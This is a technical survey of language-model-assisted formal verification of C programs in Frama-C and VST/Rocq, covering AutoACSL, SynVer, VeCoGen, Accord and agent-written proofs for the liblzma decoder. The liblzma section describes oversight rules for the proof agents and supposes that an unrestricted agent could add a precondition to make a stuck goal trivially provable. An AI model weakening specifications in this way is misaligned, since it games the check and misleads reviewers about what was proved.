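AutoACSL analyses the code before it prompts the model. It builds a *code property graph*, which combines the program's syntax with the order in which statements can run and the way values flow between them. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a function like this one:

```c
int array_average(int a[], int size) {
  int i, sum = 0;
  for (i = 0; i < size; i++) sum += a[i];
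  return sum / size;
}
```

When simply asked for a complete contract, a model wrote `requires size > 0` but nothing to prevent `sum` from overflowing. AutoACSL instead extracts facts from a graph of the program and attaches a request to each.

| Fact | In `array_average` | Annotations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on inputs | `sum += a[i]` and `sum / size` | Preconditions against overflow and division by zero |
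| Memory accesses | The function reads `a[i]` | Preconditions about valid memory, and `assigns` |
| Loop updates | While `i < size`, `sum` grows by `a[i]` | Loop invariant, `loop assigns` and `loop variant` |
| Returned values | `sum / size` | Postcondition |

For recursive functions, AutoACSL also looks for an argument that decreases with each call, which the model can use to prove termination. Frama-C checks the result, and AutoACSL returns syntax errors and unproved goals to the model until everything verifies or progress stops. If no attempt verifies completely, it keeps the one with the highest share of proved goals.

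The extra facts can mislead the model. The sample prompt for `array_average` suggests the loop invariant `0 <= i < size`, which is false after the last pass, when `i` equals `size`. The model has to correct the invariant either when it writes the annotations or after Frama-C rejects them.

With the arithmetic facts, the model added a restriction on the array's elements that rules out the overflow. One restriction that would work is this:

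```c
requires \forall integer k; 0 <= k < size ==>
  -2147483648 / size <= a[k] <= 2147483647 / size;
```

The precondition limits each element so that the sum fits even if all `size` elements are at the limit. But it also excludes the array `{2000000000, 0}`, whose sum fits. It is stronger than necessary, which helps the proof but inconveniences callers. The exact condition is that the sum of the first `k` elements fits for every `k`.

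Zhou and colleagues tested AutoACSL on 604 programs. Their June 2026 results give the share of programs with well-formed annotations and the share fully proved. The second share is apparently calculated only among programs with well-formed annotations, since it exceeds the first for Grok 4.1. If so, multiplying the two gives the share of all programs that were fully proved.

| Model | Well formed | Fully proved, of those | Fully proved, of all programs |
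|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74% | 91% | 67% |

The added facts helped most on difficult programs. With Gemini 3, they raised the full-proof rate from 44% to 77% on programs that combine loops with pointers or several arrays, and from 91% to 99% on the simplest programs. When both tools used GPT-3.5 Turbo, AutoACSL verified 45 of 57 programs and AutoSpec verified 37.

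Zhou and colleagues report an average of 16 proof obligations per program with Gemini 3 as a sign that the contracts are not trivial. That number also rises with program length and the number of safety checks, so it is a poor measure of completeness. The prompts also list the returned expression for each path, which encourages postconditions that restate the code, including any bugs.

### Logic functions, lemmas and axioms

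Some contracts need concepts that C and basic ACSL lack. ACSL lets users define a *predicate*, a named condition such as "this array is sorted", and a *logic function*, which returns a value and exists only in annotations. The sum of the first `k` elements of an array could be a logic function. Chen and colleagues use the sum of a number's decimal digits as their example. In ACSL it can look like this:

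```c
/*@ logic integer digits(integer m) =
      m <= 0 ? 0 : digits(m / 10) + m % 10;

    lemma step: \forall integer m; m > 0 ==>
      digits(m) == digits(m / 10) + m % 10;
*/
```

The C function removes the last digit of `num` on each pass and adds it to `sum`. The loop invariant is that `sum + digits(num)` equals the digit sum of the original number, which is 13 for 472.

| Moment | `sum` | `num` | `digits(num)` |
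|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 472 | 13 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 47 | 11 |
| After the second pass | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| After the third pass | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The *lemma* `step` is a general fact that helps the solver with each pass. Frama-C must also prove the lemma, here from the definition of `digits`. An *axiom* can state the same fact, but Frama-C accepts an axiom without proof.

Suppose the model mistakenly writes `digits(m)` instead of `digits(m / 10)` in `step`. For `m` equal to 1, the statement becomes `digits(1) == digits(1) + 1`, which implies that 0 equals 1. If `step` were a lemma, its proof would fail and reveal the error, but as an axiom it would contradict ordinary arithmetic, and every postcondition would follow from it, including false ones.

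Chen and colleagues asked six models for annotations under four sets of rules, with five runs per program. They excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo from the comparison because it used the required constructs in fewer than half of its attempts. The other five models could usually write these constructs, although they sometimes omitted axioms and used only predicates and logic functions. The table gives the average number of programs, out of 49, that each of these models verified at least once.

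| Annotations allowed | Failures deleted | Failures revised |
|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| Basic, predicates, logic functions and lemmas | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| Basic, predicates, logic functions and axioms | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| All | 37.0 | 39.4 |

Allowing all annotation types, instead of only basic ones, increased the number of verified programs by about five when the system deleted failed annotations, but by only two when the model could revise them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing when it could revise, because it already verified 47 of the 49 programs with basic annotations. Harder programs would be a better test of whether strong models benefit from lemmas.

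Axioms also made success less repeatable. When the system deleted failures, about 20% of the programs verified under the axiom rules succeeded in only one of the five runs, compared with 8% under the basic rules. Chen and colleagues found that axioms varied more between runs than other constructs and were more prone to errors. They do not report checking whether the axioms in successful runs were true, so some of the programs counted as verified may have proofs that depend on a false axiom.

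## Writing new C code to suit automatic proof in VST

SpecGen, AutoSpec and AutoACSL have to annotate whatever code they receive, but a tool that writes the code itself can choose a form that is easy to prove. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs* (Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, 2025) takes this approach with SynVer. A person supplies a VST contract, one language model writes a C function to meet it, and a second helps prove in Rocq that the function does. The models cannot weaken the contract, but SynVer relies on the person to have written it correctly.

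*Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs* (Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024) describes an early version of the tool, which used GPT-4o. The 2025 version uses GPT-5 mini.

### Appending two lists with a loop

Besides the contract, the first model receives the function's signature, an English description, a few examples of inputs and outputs, and two restrictions. It must use recursion instead of loops and may not add helper functions. Mukherjee and Delaware chose these restrictions after proving generated programs correct by hand and noting where the proofs needed human input.

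One of those programs, `append`, joins two linked lists. In simplified form, its contract is:

```
WITH h1 : val, l1 : list Z, h2 : val, l2 : list Z
PRE   PARAMS (h1; h2)
      SEP (listrep l1 h1; listrep l2 h2)
POST  EX q : val,
      RETURN (q)
      SEP (listrep (l1 ++ l2) q)
```

Here `listrep l1 h1` means that a linked list starts at address `h1`, holds the numbers in `l1` and ends with a null pointer. The symbol `++` joins two mathematical lists. Most C programmers would write a loop that walks to the last node:

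```c
struct sll *append(struct sll *h1, struct sll *h2) {
  if (h1 == NULL) return h2;
  struct sll *t = h1;
  while (t->next != NULL) t = t->next;
  t->next = h2;
  return h1;
}
```

During the loop, `t` points into the middle of the first list. The nodes before `t` do not end with a null pointer, so `listrep` cannot describe them, and the invariant needs a second predicate, `lseg`, for a segment of a list. Software Foundations' *Verif_append1*, a chapter of an online textbook on VST, gives an invariant that looks like this when adapted to the code above:

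```
EX a : list Z, b : Z, c : list Z, t : val, u : val,
PROP (l1 = a ++ b :: c)
SEP (lseg a h1 t; node b u t; listrep c u; listrep l2 h2)
```

The shorthand `node b u t` means that the node at address `t` holds `b` and points to `u`. The invariant splits the first list into the part already passed, the current node and the rest. If the first list is 1, 2, 3, the pieces change as follows.

| Moment | Passed (`a`) | Current (`b`) | Rest (`c`) |
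|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | empty | 1 | 2, 3 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After the second pass | 1, 2 | 3 | empty |

After the loop, the proof has to recombine the pieces of the list, using lemmas showing that a single node is a segment, that two adjacent segments form a longer one, and that a segment followed by a complete list is a complete list. The usual definition of a segment allows the last node to point to itself. Software Foundations proves that such a segment can't be followed by a non-empty list, because one node would then belong to two separate pieces of memory. A stricter definition rules out these cycles, but then two adjacent segments do not always form a segment.

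### The same function with recursion

SynVer's first model writes `append` like this instead:

```c
struct sll *append(struct sll *h1, struct sll *h2) {
  if (h1 == NULL) return h2;
  h1->next = append(h1->next, h2);
  return h1;
}
```

At the inner call, the proof can use the contract of `append`. Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [4]. The inner call receives [2, 3] and [4], and by the contract it returns [2, 3, 4]. The node that holds 1 is outside the memory passed to the call, so separation logic guarantees that the call does not change it. Linking that node to the result gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. The contract, which the person has already written, takes the place of a loop invariant.

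However, a VST proof covers only calls that return. A version of `append` whose whole body was `return append(h1, h2);` would never finish, but it would still satisfy the contract, because the proof can assume that the inner call meets that same contract.

The ban on new helper functions has a similar purpose, since every helper would need its own contract. In one example, a function swaps two numbers and then adds one to the first. SynVer rejects a version that moves the addition into a new function `add`, but accepts one that writes `*x = *x + 1` directly. The model may still call functions that the person supplies with their contracts.

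The person also has to phrase the contract to suit the tactics. To define a sorted array, Mukherjee and Delaware compare each element only with the next one, because VST's list tactic failed when the definition compared every pair. The binary search example in Verus, however, needed the definition that compares every pair.

### Searching for a proof one tactic at a time

SynVer first compiles the generated function and checks that it obeys the restrictions. If not, it sends the errors back to the model. It then starts the proof with SepAuto, a tactic that chooses its next step from the form of the current goal. Mukherjee and Delaware's 2024 description includes these cases:

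- When more code follows an `if` statement, SepAuto copies that code into both branches. Nobody then has to describe the state in which the branches meet. The price is that ten such statements in a row could produce 1,024 paths, which matters little for very short functions.
- At a function call, it works out which lists and addresses to pass to the contract from the order of the names after `WITH`.
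- At a memory access, it looks for a fact showing that the address is valid. If it knows that `h1` is not null, it splits the list at `h1` into a first node and a remainder.
- For goals about numbers, lists or memory that no longer contain code, it tries VST's automatic tactics.

When goals remain, the second model proposes up to five tactics for the next step. Rocq runs them and reports which ones work. The search continues from a tactic that works, and SepAuto simplifies the new goals. The search rejects a tactic that leads back to an earlier goal, as when one step rewrites an equation from left to right and the next reverses it. At a dead end, it backtracks and tries another proposal.

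The first branch of `append` shows why backtracking is necessary. When `h1` is null, the function returns `h2`, and the proof must name the address `q` where the joined list starts. The correct tactic is `Exists h2`. If the model generates `Exists h1`, Rocq accepts the step, but the remaining goal is then to prove that the second list starts at a null pointer, which is false whenever that list has any elements. The mistake wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

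### Results with GPT-5 mini

Mukherjee and colleagues tested SynVer on 48 specifications. The generated functions averaged 10 lines, and each complete proof took about 7.5 minutes on average.

| Kind of program | Programs | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (numbers and arrays) | 19 | 11 |
| Heap (pointers, linked lists and search trees) | 24 | 21 |
| API (calls to supplied functions) | 5 | 2 |
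| All | 48 | 34 |

Programs with linked lists and trees did better here than programs with arrays, although linked structures are usually considered harder. One likely reason is that SepAuto comes with lemmas about singly linked lists and binary search trees. For any other linked structure, a person would first have to define its layout in separation logic and prove such lemmas.

GPT-5 mini wrote every program correctly at the first attempt, so the incomplete results are due to the proofs. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the model's training data may have included many of these standard functions. In 2024, GPT-4o needed three attempts at a function that builds a skewed search tree from an array. It inserted the keys without sorting them until it was explicitly prompted to sort.

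The comparison with other provers separates the contribution of the language model from that of the VST-specific tactics.

| Prover | Programs fully verified, of 48 |
|---|---|
| Rango | 3 |
| Tactician | 6 |
| SepAuto alone | 10 |
| SynVer's full search | 34 |
| SA++ | 38 |

Rango and Tactician are general-purpose machine-learning provers for Rocq and do not specialize in VST. SA++ extends SepAuto, uses no language model, and took about 100 hours of human work. SynVer proved nearly as many programs without that work. Together, SynVer and SA++ proved 42 of the 48 programs, including four that only SynVer proved and eight that only SA++ proved.

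SuSLik takes an older approach, using fixed rules instead of a language model to derive C-like programs from separation-logic contracts. It produced 31 of the 43 basic and heap programs (9 basic and 22 heap), compared with the 32 that SynVer fully verified, although SuSLik's contracts for insertion and deletion were slightly weaker. SuSLik has no rules for calling supplied functions. It also failed to produce a function that allocates a list of `n` elements, because its rule for splitting into cases requires the precondition to mention memory, and this function's precondition mentions only the number `n`. A language model can write the `if` statement needed here without deriving it.

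### Where proofs stop

For the other 14 programs, SynVer produced a partial proof and left the open goals to a person. The search often failed to find the right value for a "there exists" statement, as in the first branch of `append`. It failed for this reason on `arrayMember`, which checks whether an array contains a given value, and on `addLast`. Two simplified versions of the search each proved one of these programs. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's answers, so the total of 34 would probably change somewhat in another run.

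Finding the right helper lemma was another obstacle. One simplified search got stuck on `listDelBeg` for this reason, but the full search completed the proof. SA++ failed on `popHighest` because its built-in collection lacked the necessary lemma, which the language model identified.

The 2024 version, in which SepAuto worked without a second model, had two further difficulties. SepAuto had no special support for *separating implication*, which appears in the contract of `bstMinNode`, a function on search trees. This operator, written P −∗ Q, describes memory that would satisfy Q if one added a separate piece satisfying P, and is useful for describing a tree with one node removed. SepAuto also had difficulty with postconditions that combine several conditions with "and" and "or", as in `firstodd`, where it left three goals unproved.

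Mukherjee and Delaware also gave GPT-4o's programs to other verifiers, with the contract as the only annotation. Frama-C proved 17 of the 19 basic programs but only 4 of the 23 heap programs. RefinedC, which like VST uses separation logic and produces Rocq proofs, proved 5 of the basic programs and 20 of the heap programs. Avoiding loops therefore helps with other verifiers too, but it does not make Frama-C suitable for linked lists. An earlier Frama-C project needed 1,400 lines of annotations for 176 lines of C in the linked-list module of the operating system Contiki.

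### VeCoGen, a parallel for Frama-C

*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) also has a model write C code for a fixed contract, but the contract is in ACSL. The model writes ten candidate programs, and Frama-C checks them with WP and RTE. If none verifies, VeCoGen picks one of the programs that pass the most tests and returns it to the model with the error messages, for up to ten rounds.

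With GPT-3.5 Turbo, VeCoGen solved 13 of 15 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, nine of them before any feedback. It solved 14 with GPT-4o and all 15 with Llama 3.1 70B. When it generated a hundred candidate programs without feedback, it solved 12, so most of the benefit came from generating many candidates.

VeCoGen's prompt ablation shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo relied mainly on the English description.

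| Description in the prompt | Solved at first | Solved after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| English and ACSL | 9 | 13 |
| English only | 10 | 13 |
| ACSL only | 7 | 8 |

Frama-C still checked every program against the ACSL contract, including those that the model wrote without seeing it.

All 15 problems can be solved without loops, and the prompt forbids loops. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues attribute one failure to the model's habit of writing them anyway. That problem was to calculate the smallest possible number of failed exams from the number of exams and the total of the marks. The model's last attempt had no loop, but it was plainly wrong because it ignored the number of exams.

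Industrial code was much harder. In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), ten models tried to write three modules from real vehicles. Of the 800 attempts at each module, 540 verified for the first, but only 59 for the second and 46 for the third.

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang et al., 2025) drops both the fixed contract and the ban on loops. The model writes the code, the contract and the loop invariants from an English description. The system keeps a population of candidate programs and combines and alters the best ones. Its best configuration verified 90.36% of the test problems. A candidate earns one point for correct syntax and one for passing WP, and the search stops at two points. This score does not reward stronger contracts, so the 90.36% is not comparable with results for human-written contracts.

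### The cost of avoiding loops

Recursion can use far more memory than a loop because each unfinished call occupies stack space. The recursive `append` can store the result in `h1->next` only after the inner call returns, so a list with a million nodes needs about a million unfinished calls at once. The VST proof does not cover stack overflow.

Some functions avoid this problem through *tail recursion*, in which the recursive call is the last step and the compiler can replace it with a jump. SynVer consistently produced tail-recursive functions for the 21 specifications that allow them, and GCC compiled all 21 into code equivalent to a loop.

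That does not satisfy the coding rules for safety-critical software. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 17.2* describes a ban on functions that call themselves, directly or indirectly, because their stack use is hard to determine. The rule applies to the source code, so even a tail-recursive function breaks it. VeCoGen's programs comply because they contain neither loops nor recursion, but this excludes tasks that process arrays of arbitrary length.

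For new code not subject to such rules, SynVer's restrictions are a reasonable tradeoff. They are of little use for existing C code, most of which contains loops and helper functions. Rewriting a tested function recursively to prove it correct would give users new code to adopt, and the proof would not apply to the original.

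## Agents proving the liblzma decoder safe in VST

In August 2026, Shlyakhtun and colleagues reported VST proofs for 27 existing functions of liblzma, the compression library behind the xz tools. Mukherjee and colleagues' SynVer, by contrast, writes its own C functions and can leave out whatever is hard to prove. For liblzma, people wrote and approved the contracts, agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

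### A decoder for untrusted files

LZMA compression replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier output. To store `abcabc`, a file can contain the letters `a`, `b` and `c`, followed by an instruction to go back three bytes and copy three bytes. The decoder keeps its recent output in a buffer called the dictionary and copies from there.

A corrupt or malicious file might contain an instruction to copy data from 100 bytes back when the decoder has produced only three bytes. The decoder (*lzma_decoder.c*, by Pavlov, Collin and Tan) therefore checks each distance and returns an error if the dictionary does not reach back that far. A proof of memory safety has to show that such checks are enough for every possible file.

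The decoder must also be able to stop almost anywhere, because a program may pass it a file in pieces, and a piece can end in the middle of an instruction. When a piece runs out, the decoder saves its state, returns, and continues from the same point when the next piece arrives. The source defines 23 such points, and the proof has to cover all of them.

`lzma_decode` decodes the basic format, LZMA1. A newer format, LZMA2, divides the data into chunks, some compressed with LZMA1 and others stored uncompressed. `lzma2_decode` reads the header of each chunk and passes compressed chunks to the LZMA1 decoder. These two and 20 other decoder functions have complete proofs, as do five supporting functions that allocate and free memory, copy buffers and connect decoding stages.

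### What the theorems cover

As usual in VST, the theorems show that the functions have no run-time errors and that any result they return satisfies the postcondition, provided that the preconditions hold and the functions they call meet their contracts. They do not prove termination. The postconditions state that the C code agrees with a *functional model*, a mathematical description of the decoder written in Rocq. The theorems do not show that this model correctly describes the LZMA format. They also do not show that decompressing a file restores the original data, because the proofs do not cover the encoders.

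Shlyakhtun and colleagues used a Rocq command that lists every unproved statement a theorem depends on. Besides VST's standard axioms, the list contains only assumptions about memory allocation, mainly that `malloc` and `free` satisfy their contracts.

The proofs also exclude the code that reads the surrounding `.xz` file structure, and other parts of liblzma have had memory bugs recently. According to XZ Utils, the project that maintains the library, invalid input could make the multithreaded `.xz` decoder use memory it had already freed. A separate XZ Utils advisory describes a buffer overflow that an AI agent from the security company Cantina found in the functions that manage a file's index. Collin (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*, announced another fix on September 9, shortly after the study. Four functions that set up decoders, none of them among the 27 with proofs, could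 lead to an invalid memory write if an allocation failed and the program then reused the decoder.

That release also made the LZMA2 decoder detect some corrupt inputs earlier, so even the verified part of the library has changed since it was verified. A proof about the source code would not have exposed the 2024 backdoor, which an attacker inserted into the library's build.

### Changes to the C code

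VST's reasoning rules cover less of the C language than CompCert does. They exclude `goto` and assignments that copy a whole structure, and `lzma_decode` uses both. In outline, its main loop looks like this:

```c
switch (coder->sequence)
while (true) {
  /* ... */
  case SEQ_LITERAL:
    /* decode one byte; if the input runs out: */
    coder->sequence = SEQ_LITERAL;
    goto out;
  /* ... */
}
out:
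  /* save the decoder's state */
  return ret;
```

When the decoder resumes, the `switch` jumps into the middle of the `while` loop, a technique called Duff's device. When the input runs out, `goto out` jumps to the one block that saves the state. Shlyakhtun and colleagues had to rewrite these and a few other constructs.

| In liblzma | In the verified version |
|---|---|
| A `switch` that jumps into a loop | A structured state machine |
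| `goto out` | A macro that inserts a copy of the saving code and returns |
| Copying a whole structure | Copying or setting its fields one by one |
| Structures without names | The same structures with names |

They also added some code that the decoder never calls, so that the translator would include the small dictionary functions in its output.

The decoder deliberately computes a pointer to the position just before an array, and a comment by Pavlov and colleagues acknowledges that this violates the C standard. The code could stay because CompCert allows such a pointer as long as the program does not use it to access memory.

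The theorems apply to the rewritten code. Shlyakhtun and colleagues acknowledge that extending them to liblzma itself would require showing that the two versions behave identically. Many users also run hand-written assembly that the theorems do not cover. By default, when GCC or Clang compiles the library for 64-bit x86 processors, this assembly replaces several of the C macros in *range_decoder.h* for reading compressed bits.

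### Testing the model before proving anything

If the functional model is wrong, agents can spend many sessions trying to prove a false theorem. Shlyakhtun and colleagues therefore compared the model with the running C program first. A debugger paused the program whenever `lzma_decode` started or returned, and a script recorded the function's inputs and the resulting state. Rocq then ran the model on the same inputs.

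An error in the saved state may have no effect until a later call, so comparing only the decompressed output would have revealed less. The researchers also used small buffers to force the decoder to stop and resume. The tests led to six corrections, including one to how the model updated its state when it ran out of input.

### How the agents divided the work

Each goal in a VST proof lists what is known at one point in the code and what must follow from it. For `lzma_decode`, the researchers' tools extracted goals from the main proof and wrote them to separate files as 28 smaller proofs. An agent could then work on one without loading the rest of the function.

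A coordinator gave each agent a single proof file and the goals to work on. Since an agent could edit only that file, several could work in parallel without overwriting each other's proofs. The coordinator's instructions were to explain what had changed since the last session but not to prescribe tactics.

The agents worked with a running copy of Rocq, so they could try one tactic, read the remaining goals and look up existing lemmas without recompiling the whole file each time. They compiled the file at the end of the session, leaving the command `admit` wherever a goal was still open. Rocq accepts a file with `admit` but does not count the theorem as proved. None of the proofs of the 27 finished theorems contains `admit`.

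A long proof takes more than one session, so each agent also left a handoff file for the next. It described the current state, the planned next steps and any pitfalls, but not the history of the work. The instructions forbade agents to discard proof steps that Rocq had accepted.

Agents could add lemmas if they proved them, but they could not change a definition, a contract or the statement of an existing lemma. If a goal seemed unprovable, they had to explain why and propose one specific correction without applying it. They could not commit their work to the project, and the coordinator recompiled it independently before it was committed.

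Without these restrictions, an agent stuck on a goal could have added a precondition that made the goal easy to prove. Li and colleagues, by contrast, let agents write the contracts as well.

### Repairing an invariant

The rule applied during the proof of `lzma2_decode`. Each LZMA2 chunk header begins with a control byte. A value of 128 or more means that compressed data follows, and a value of 1 or 2 means that the decoder should copy the data unchanged. While the decoder reads the rest of the header, it stores the next phase in `next_sequence`.

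The loop invariant relates the `Copy` phase to the state of the LZMA1 decoder inside the LZMA2 decoder. In the model, the inner decoder is `Sized` when its output size has been set but it still needs a reset. It must not be `Sized` when the `Copy` phase begins.

At the end of a header, the code moves to the phase in `next_sequence`. An agent therefore had to prove that this phase was not `Copy` if the inner decoder was `Sized`. The invariant did not imply this, because it allowed `next_sequence` to be `Copy` whatever the state of the inner decoder.

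The agent reported that the goal did not follow from the invariant, but that the C code could never reach the state where the goal failed. Its argument depended on the two kinds of header.

| Control byte | Possible next phases | Can the inner decoder be `Sized`? |
|---|---|---|
| 128 or more | `Lzma`, `Properties` | Yes |
| 1 or 2 | `Copy` | No, because this path leaves it as it was |

It proposed restricting the part of the invariant that allowed `Copy`. In simplified notation, the change was:

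```
Before:  next_sequence = Copy
After:   next_sequence = Copy
         and stage <> Sized
         and (sequence = Compressed0 or sequence = Compressed1)
```

The last line means the decoder must be reading one of the header's two size bytes. On June 28, 2026, the person responsible for the specifications checked the argument and approved the new clause.

A stronger invariant gives a proof more facts to use but also more to establish. In the next session, on the same day, agents proved the new clause at the nine places where it had to hold and adapted the places that relied on it. The same gap then appeared in the branches for uncompressed data. An agent reported it in the same way, and agents completed the proof in the following session.

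The sorting function in Frama-C had a similar gap when its inner loop lacked `front_small`. To find the missing clause here, the agent had to trace how other branches set `next_sequence`. The example shows that an agent can find such a clause, but Shlyakhtun and colleagues have no count of how often agents' proposals were wrong.

### A null pointer with no input

The proof work exposed one defect in liblzma. Programs pass data to the library through the function `lzma_code`, which accepts a null pointer as the input if the input length is zero. During raw LZMA1 decoding, such a call normally causes no trouble until the decoder has read the first five bytes of the data. Before then, `lzma_decode` returns early. Afterwards, the call reaches two macros that contain these calculations:

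```c
rc_in_ptr = in + in_pos;             /* NULL + 0    */
in_pos = (size_t)(rc_in_ptr - in);   /* NULL - NULL */
```

Both calculations have undefined behavior because the current C standard defines pointer arithmetic only within an array or just past its end. This is true even though the code does not read memory through the null pointer. A compiler may assume that undefined behavior never occurs, so it could in principle optimize the program in a way that breaks it.

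The practical risk is small. Popov and Ballman state in *Allow zero length operations on null pointers* (2024) that Clang never exploits this rule, and they found no sign in simple tests that GCC does. They proposed defining the first result as a null pointer and the second as zero. Myers reported in *Handling C2Y zero-length operations on null pointers* (October 2024) that the C committee had accepted the proposal for the next version of the standard.

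The library's developers had already handled a related case in XZ Utils' *common.c*. The code there skips a call to `memcpy` when there is nothing to copy because, according to a comment, the pointers might be null. The decoder's macros have no such check.

Shlyakhtun and colleagues handled the problem with a precondition on `lzma_decode` that excludes the call, so the theorem does not cover it even though the library's interface permits it. The precondition on `absolute` in Frama-C likewise left callers to avoid the smallest integer, but the callers of `lzma_decode` include unverified programs. The new C standard will not fix this by itself, because the theorem depends on CompCert's definition of C.

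### Why one function needed 183,268 lines

The proof of `lzma_decode` is about 540 times as long as the function, and the proof of `lzma2_decode` is 58 times as long as its function. These ratios count whole proof files, including the supporting lemmas that the "main proof" in the table leaves out.

| | `lzma_decode` | `lzma2_decode` |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C | 338 | 98 |
| Lines of C after macro expansion | 1,934 | 110 |
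| Clight statements | 2,717 | 120 |
| Lines of contract | 76 | 144 |
| Lines of proof, all files | 183,268 | 5,643 |
| Lines of main proof | 101,854 | 4,590 |
| Main proof lines per statement | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The two main proofs are almost equally long per Clight statement. The difference comes from the preprocessor, which replaces each macro with the code it stands for before the proof begins.

Much of that expansion comes from the macro that replaced `goto out`. The verified source uses it directly 13 times, but other macros also contain it, so the expanded function has 32 copies of the saving code. Each copy has about 55 Clight statements, and together they make up about 65% of the function's 2,717 statements. With a single copy, as in liblzma, the function would have roughly 1,000. The proof also has to establish the full postcondition at every copy, for a decoder that has stopped partway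 through an instruction.

The proofs are repetitive. About 42% of the lines in the 28 extracted proofs belong to blocks that occur word for word in more than one proof, and only about 2% step through C code. The argument that the decoder's state still satisfies 18 conditions appears 63 times. A shared lemma could have replaced many of these copies, but agents that each worked on one file may have found it easier to repeat the argument.

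Rocq checks every copy, so the repetition does not make the theorem less reliable, but maintainers have more to repair when the C code changes. People who want to know what the theorems mean can skip the proofs and read the contracts and models. These total about 9,000 lines for the whole project, including some supporting proofs about the part of the decoder that reads compressed bits. The automatically extracted goal statements take up another 775,768 lines.

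### The missing cost figures

The project's records list 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days for `lzma_decode` alone, or about 23 a day. The finished proof averages roughly 115 lines per session. Shlyakhtun and colleagues used Claude Code 2.1.218. They lacked the interaction logs needed to calculate the agents' working hours, the cost of the service, the time people spent on review or the share of sessions that made progress.

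No human team has proved the same functions, so the study cannot show whether the agents saved money or labor. People also had to write the models and contracts, adapt the C code and build the tools that connected the agents to Rocq. According to Shlyakhtun and colleagues, once agents were writing the proofs, the main engineering problems were modeling the C code, running Rocq reliably and giving the agents useful feedback.

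## Agents writing both contracts and proofs for C libraries in VST

For liblzma, people wrote the contracts and agents wrote only the proofs. In Accord, a system by Li and colleagues, language models write both. Accord takes a C library and a description of what it should do, and produces VST contracts, Rocq proofs that the code satisfies them, and a model of the order in which other programs may call the library's functions. People then judge whether these outputs match the requirements. Li and colleagues use a small linked-list library to show why a contract and its proof have to be developed together.

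### A contract that stalls at `c = c + 1`

One function in the library counts the elements of a list:

```c
int list_length(struct list *l) {
  int c = 0;
  for (struct node *cur = l->head; cur != NULL; cur = cur->next)
    c = c + 1;
  return c;
}
```

A natural first contract, in the simplified notation used earlier, is:

```
WITH l : val, xs : list Z
PRE   PROP ()
      PARAMS (l)
      SEP (listrep xs l)
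POST  RETURN (Vint (Int.repr (Zlength xs)))
      SEP (listrep xs l)
```

The empty `PROP ()` means that the contract requires only a well-formed list at address `l`. The postcondition requires the function to return the length of the list and leave its contents unchanged, which looks right.

The loop invariant splits `xs` into the front part that the loop has counted and the rest, and states that `c` equals the length of the front part. The three usual loop goals are easy to prove, but the proof stalls at `c = c + 1`, where VST requires a proof that the new value fits into an `int`. The contract does not limit the length of `xs`, so it allows a list of 2,147,483,648 elements, which would overflow the counter. At 16 bytes per node, such a list takes 32 GiB, which a large server could hold.

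One more condition in the precondition repairs the contract:

```
PROP (Zlength xs <= Int.max_signed)
```

Whenever the loop body runs, at least one element is still uncounted, so `c + 1` is at most the length of the whole list. The precondition now guarantees that this length fits. As with `absolute` in Frama-C, callers become responsible for avoiding the extreme case.

Other preconditions would also have allowed the proof to succeed. For example, requiring the list to be empty would make the proof trivial but the function useless. Whoever revises the contract therefore has to choose a precondition that real callers can meet.

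### A proved contract that callers cannot use

The library also has functions to create a list, add an element at the front, remove an element and free the list. Suppose the contract of `list_push` guarantees only that some list `ys` is at address `l` after the call. Rocq accepts a proof of this contract, because `ys` can be whatever list the function produced. A similarly weak contract for `list_remove` is provable for the same reason.

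A program that uses the library now has a problem. It creates a list, adds 1 and then 2, removes 1 and gets the length.

| Call | Known from the weak contracts | Known from the revised contracts |
|---|---|---|
| `list_new()` | The list is empty | The list is empty |
| `list_push(l, 1)` | Some list | 1 |
| `list_push(l, 2)` | Some list | 2, 1 |
| `list_remove(l, 1)` | Some list | 2 |
| `list_length(l)` | Precondition unprovable | Returns 1 |

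The list has one element, but the weak contracts give no upper limit on its length, so nobody can prove the precondition of `list_length`. The revised contract of `list_push` specifies that the new list is `v :: xs`, the old list with `v` in front. Under its revised contract, `list_remove` returns the old list without its first `v`, or the unchanged list if it contains no `v`.

If the code included a `main` function that made these calls, the proof of `main` would get stuck and reveal the weak contracts. Most libraries have no such function because they are written for other programs to call, so every function can have a finished proof while the contracts remain useless in combination.

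### How an interface protocol exposes the weak contract

Accord replaces the missing `main` with an *interface protocol*, a model of the permitted call sequences. Its states record what the library holds between calls. For the linked-list library, a state lists the address and contents of every live list, together with the memory allocator's resources. For each function, the protocol defines when a call is allowed (the *guard*) and the possible outcomes, each with a return value and a next state.

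The guard of `list_length` requires that the list appear in the current state and that its length fit into an `int`. The only outcome returns the length and leaves the state unchanged. For `list_push`, the next state has `v` at the front of the list.

The protocol and the contracts are separate statements, so agents have to prove that they agree. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition in a function's contract, and let P′ and Q′ be what the protocol says about a call from a given state. For every permitted call there must be a frame F, meaning the resources that the call does not touch, such as the other lists, with

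P′ ⊢ F ∗ P  and  F ∗ Q ⊢ Q′.

The symbol ⊢ means "implies". The first condition requires the state and the guard together to satisfy the function's precondition. The second requires the function's postcondition, together with the untouched resources, to match one of the declared outcomes.

The weak `list_push` contract fails the second condition because its Q allows any list, whereas Q′ requires `v :: xs`, so an agent has to strengthen the contract. However, the check works only if the protocol is strong enough. If the protocol also specified "some list" as the outcome, the proof would succeed, and a reviewer would have to notice that no client could then justify a call to `list_length`.

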